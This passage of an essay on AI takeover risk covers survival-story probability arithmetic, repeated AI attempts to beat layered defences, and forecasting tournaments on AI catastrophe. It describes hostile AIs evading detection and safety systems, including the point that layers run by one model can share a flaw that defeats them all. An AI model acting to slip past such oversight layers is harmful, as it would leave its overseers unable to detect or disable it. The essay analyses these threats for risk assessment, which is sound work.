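People have several ways to survive as well. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four:

- AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity, because the science is too hard.
- People ban the research that would make it so powerful.
- Powerful AIs exist, but their goals give them no reason to destroy humanity.
- Some AIs do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

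Any one of the four survival stories is enough to save humanity, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Cappelen and his fellow philosophers multiply the chance that each fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50 per cent chance of working, humanity's chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent. An optimist who gives each 90 per cent gets 0.01 per cent, and a pessimist who gives each 10 per cent gets 66 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues argue that every survival story faces serious difficulties, which makes the optimist's 90 per cent unreasonable, and they conclude that the risk is at least about 5 per cent.

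Bans and the detection of dangerous AIs are human countermeasures. For someone who gives each story a 50 per cent chance, leaving those two out raises the estimated risk from 6.25 to 25 per cent.

But these figures aren't estimates of takeover. Cappelen and colleagues count a future as survival even if AIs have political control, provided they leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. That is a takeover on the usual definition, so takeover must be at least as likely as their figures for disaster.

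One survival story can also make another less likely. In their example, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the disaster is averted, nobody bans further research, and by 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same system and destroys humanity. They suggest that safety researchers should plan how to use accidents to win support for a ban, as well as trying to prevent them. But they accept that a near-accident might be enough to cause a ban, so a company that stops an attack can help by publicizing it.

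### Whether the AI has to win only once

Cappelen and his co-authors are most pessimistic about detecting and disabling hostile AIs, because people would have to keep doing it for thousands of years. Scott Alexander similarly argues in Astral Codex Ten that people must win every time, while the AI needs to win only once.

The arithmetic is the same as for exposure over many hidden steps. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, at least one succeeds with probability

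1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Over a long enough period, even very good defences fail. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the AI has a 63 per cent chance of winning within 100 attempts and a more than 99 per cent chance within 500.

This assumes that *p* stays the same. Suppose instead that the first attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and that people learn enough from each failed attempt to halve the chance of the next. The AI's total chance of succeeding never exceeds about 19 per cent, however often it tries. If *p* stayed at 10 per cent, the total would reach 65 per cent after ten attempts.

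People do have to learn quickly, though. If the chance of success falls more slowly, from 10 per cent to 5, then 3.3, then 2.5 (10 per cent divided by the number of the attempt), the chance that at least one attempt has succeeded reaches 41 per cent after 100 attempts and keeps rising towards certainty. In general, people have some chance of holding out for ever only if the chances of success for all future attempts add up to a finite number.

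People probably wouldn't learn that fast. OpenAI's repairs in early July 2026 didn't hold its agents back for long. AIs also improve between attempts. Cappelen and colleagues expect periods of safety and danger to alternate, and think that enough periods of danger would be fatal even if people were safe most of the time.

Alexander's asymmetry also looks different within a single attempt, where the AI has to beat every layer of defence and people need only one to hold. If there are three layers and each fails independently 10 per cent of the time, an attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, and 100 attempts give the AI a 9.5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. With only one such layer, the AI would almost certainly succeed within 100 attempts.

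Layers lose most of this advantage if they share a flaw. Suppose that in 2 per cent of attempts the AI finds a weakness that defeats all three layers at once, perhaps because the same model runs them all. Its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts then rises from 9.5 to 88 per cent, and a fourth layer with the same weakness would barely lower that figure.

The slogan also fits better when "the AI" means every AI anyone ever builds, because a particular AI may not get a second attempt once its developer catches it.

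### What forecasters have said

From June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They estimated how likely various dangers were and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 3 per cent chance that it would cause extinction by then. The median superforecaster gave a 2.13 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction.

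To find out why they disagreed so much, the Institute brought together 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert 31. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so an AI that ruled over billions of living people wouldn't count.

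Both the conjunctive and disjunctive arguments came up in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Yael, the alias of one of the worried experts, summed up the sceptics' case as "Extinction looks conjunctive" and her own side's as "Non-extinction looks conjunctive". A commenter on the report noticed that the sceptics left out the second argument when they summarised the worried group's best ones. The sceptics otherwise described the other side well, but they may not have fully appreciated this argument.

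In a recorded call, a sceptic, Blake, said he doubted any particular disaster because things could turn out in a great many ways. Wesley, from the worried group, asked why nearly all the unpredicted outcomes should be good. Both were reasoning about routes that nobody had listed. Blake assumed that people usually survive, and Wesley assumed that most possible futures have no people in them, so listing more routes would probably not have changed either one's mind.

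The sceptics and the worried group disagreed about four main subjects: how soon very capable AI would arrive, how often AIs would have goals that led them to kill everyone, how hard killing everyone would be, and whether the human response would be adequate. Sceptics expected governments and companies to put safeguards in place as the danger grew. One of them, James, compared humanity to an immune system. The worried group replied that regulation usually comes years after the first problems, and that the world's efforts on nuclear weapons and climate change hadn't been good enough.

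Rosenberg and colleagues didn't find a single figure for how much each group relied on the human response, but some of the answers give a rough idea. Six of the worried experts lowered their forecasts during the project, and three of them said one reason was that the public and policymakers had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. One lowered their forecast from 60 to 30 per cent, partly for this reason. All 11 worried experts and six of the 11 sceptics said that the regulation described in one question would lower their estimate of the risk.

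Asked about a series of worsening AI incidents, eight of 11 sceptics said they would become more worried. Four of the seven worried experts who answered said they would become less worried, presumably because they thought such incidents would make people act. James added that his forecast was low partly because other people's were high, since worried researchers would do the work that kept everyone safe.

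The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30 per cent, and the worried group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping events. The worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Four more centuries would give people far more time to build defences, but would also let small risks add up for much longer.

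Neither group has since earned much extra trust from its short-term forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined the first 38 tournament questions with known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts 8.6 per cent. Across all 38 questions the groups were about equally accurate, and the most accurate forecasters did not share a particular view of the long-term risks. The sceptics' poor record on AI progress is a reason to doubt their timelines, but it is much weaker evidence on whether they are right that society would respond.

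Newer forecasts still differ widely. In May and June 2026, a panel of experts surveyed by the Institute put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity at 0.3 per cent by 2030, 2 per cent by 2050 and 5 per cent by 2100. In September the Institute put similar questions to four leading AI models, whose median answers were 0.47, 6 and 12.3 per cent (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) contrasts the models' low near-term figures with the view of Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

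Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such numbers shouldn't guide policy at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, which they reposted in 2026, they argue that no validated model or method supports these estimates. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Institute's expert panel. Their criticism applies equally to a sceptic's estimate of 0.12 per cent and a worried expert's estimate of 20 per cent.

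Forecasts also differ in what they assume people will do. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But they were asked to assume that nobody added new safeguards, and $100 billion of damage could count as a catastrophe. Their estimates are therefore compatible with the expert panel's 0.3 per cent.

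To measure how much the human response matters, forecasters would have to estimate the risk of the same disaster with and without it. The Institute has published preliminary forecasts of this sort, in which AI models consider different policies. The models now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported in November 2026 that they did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the models were still behind the top superforecasters.
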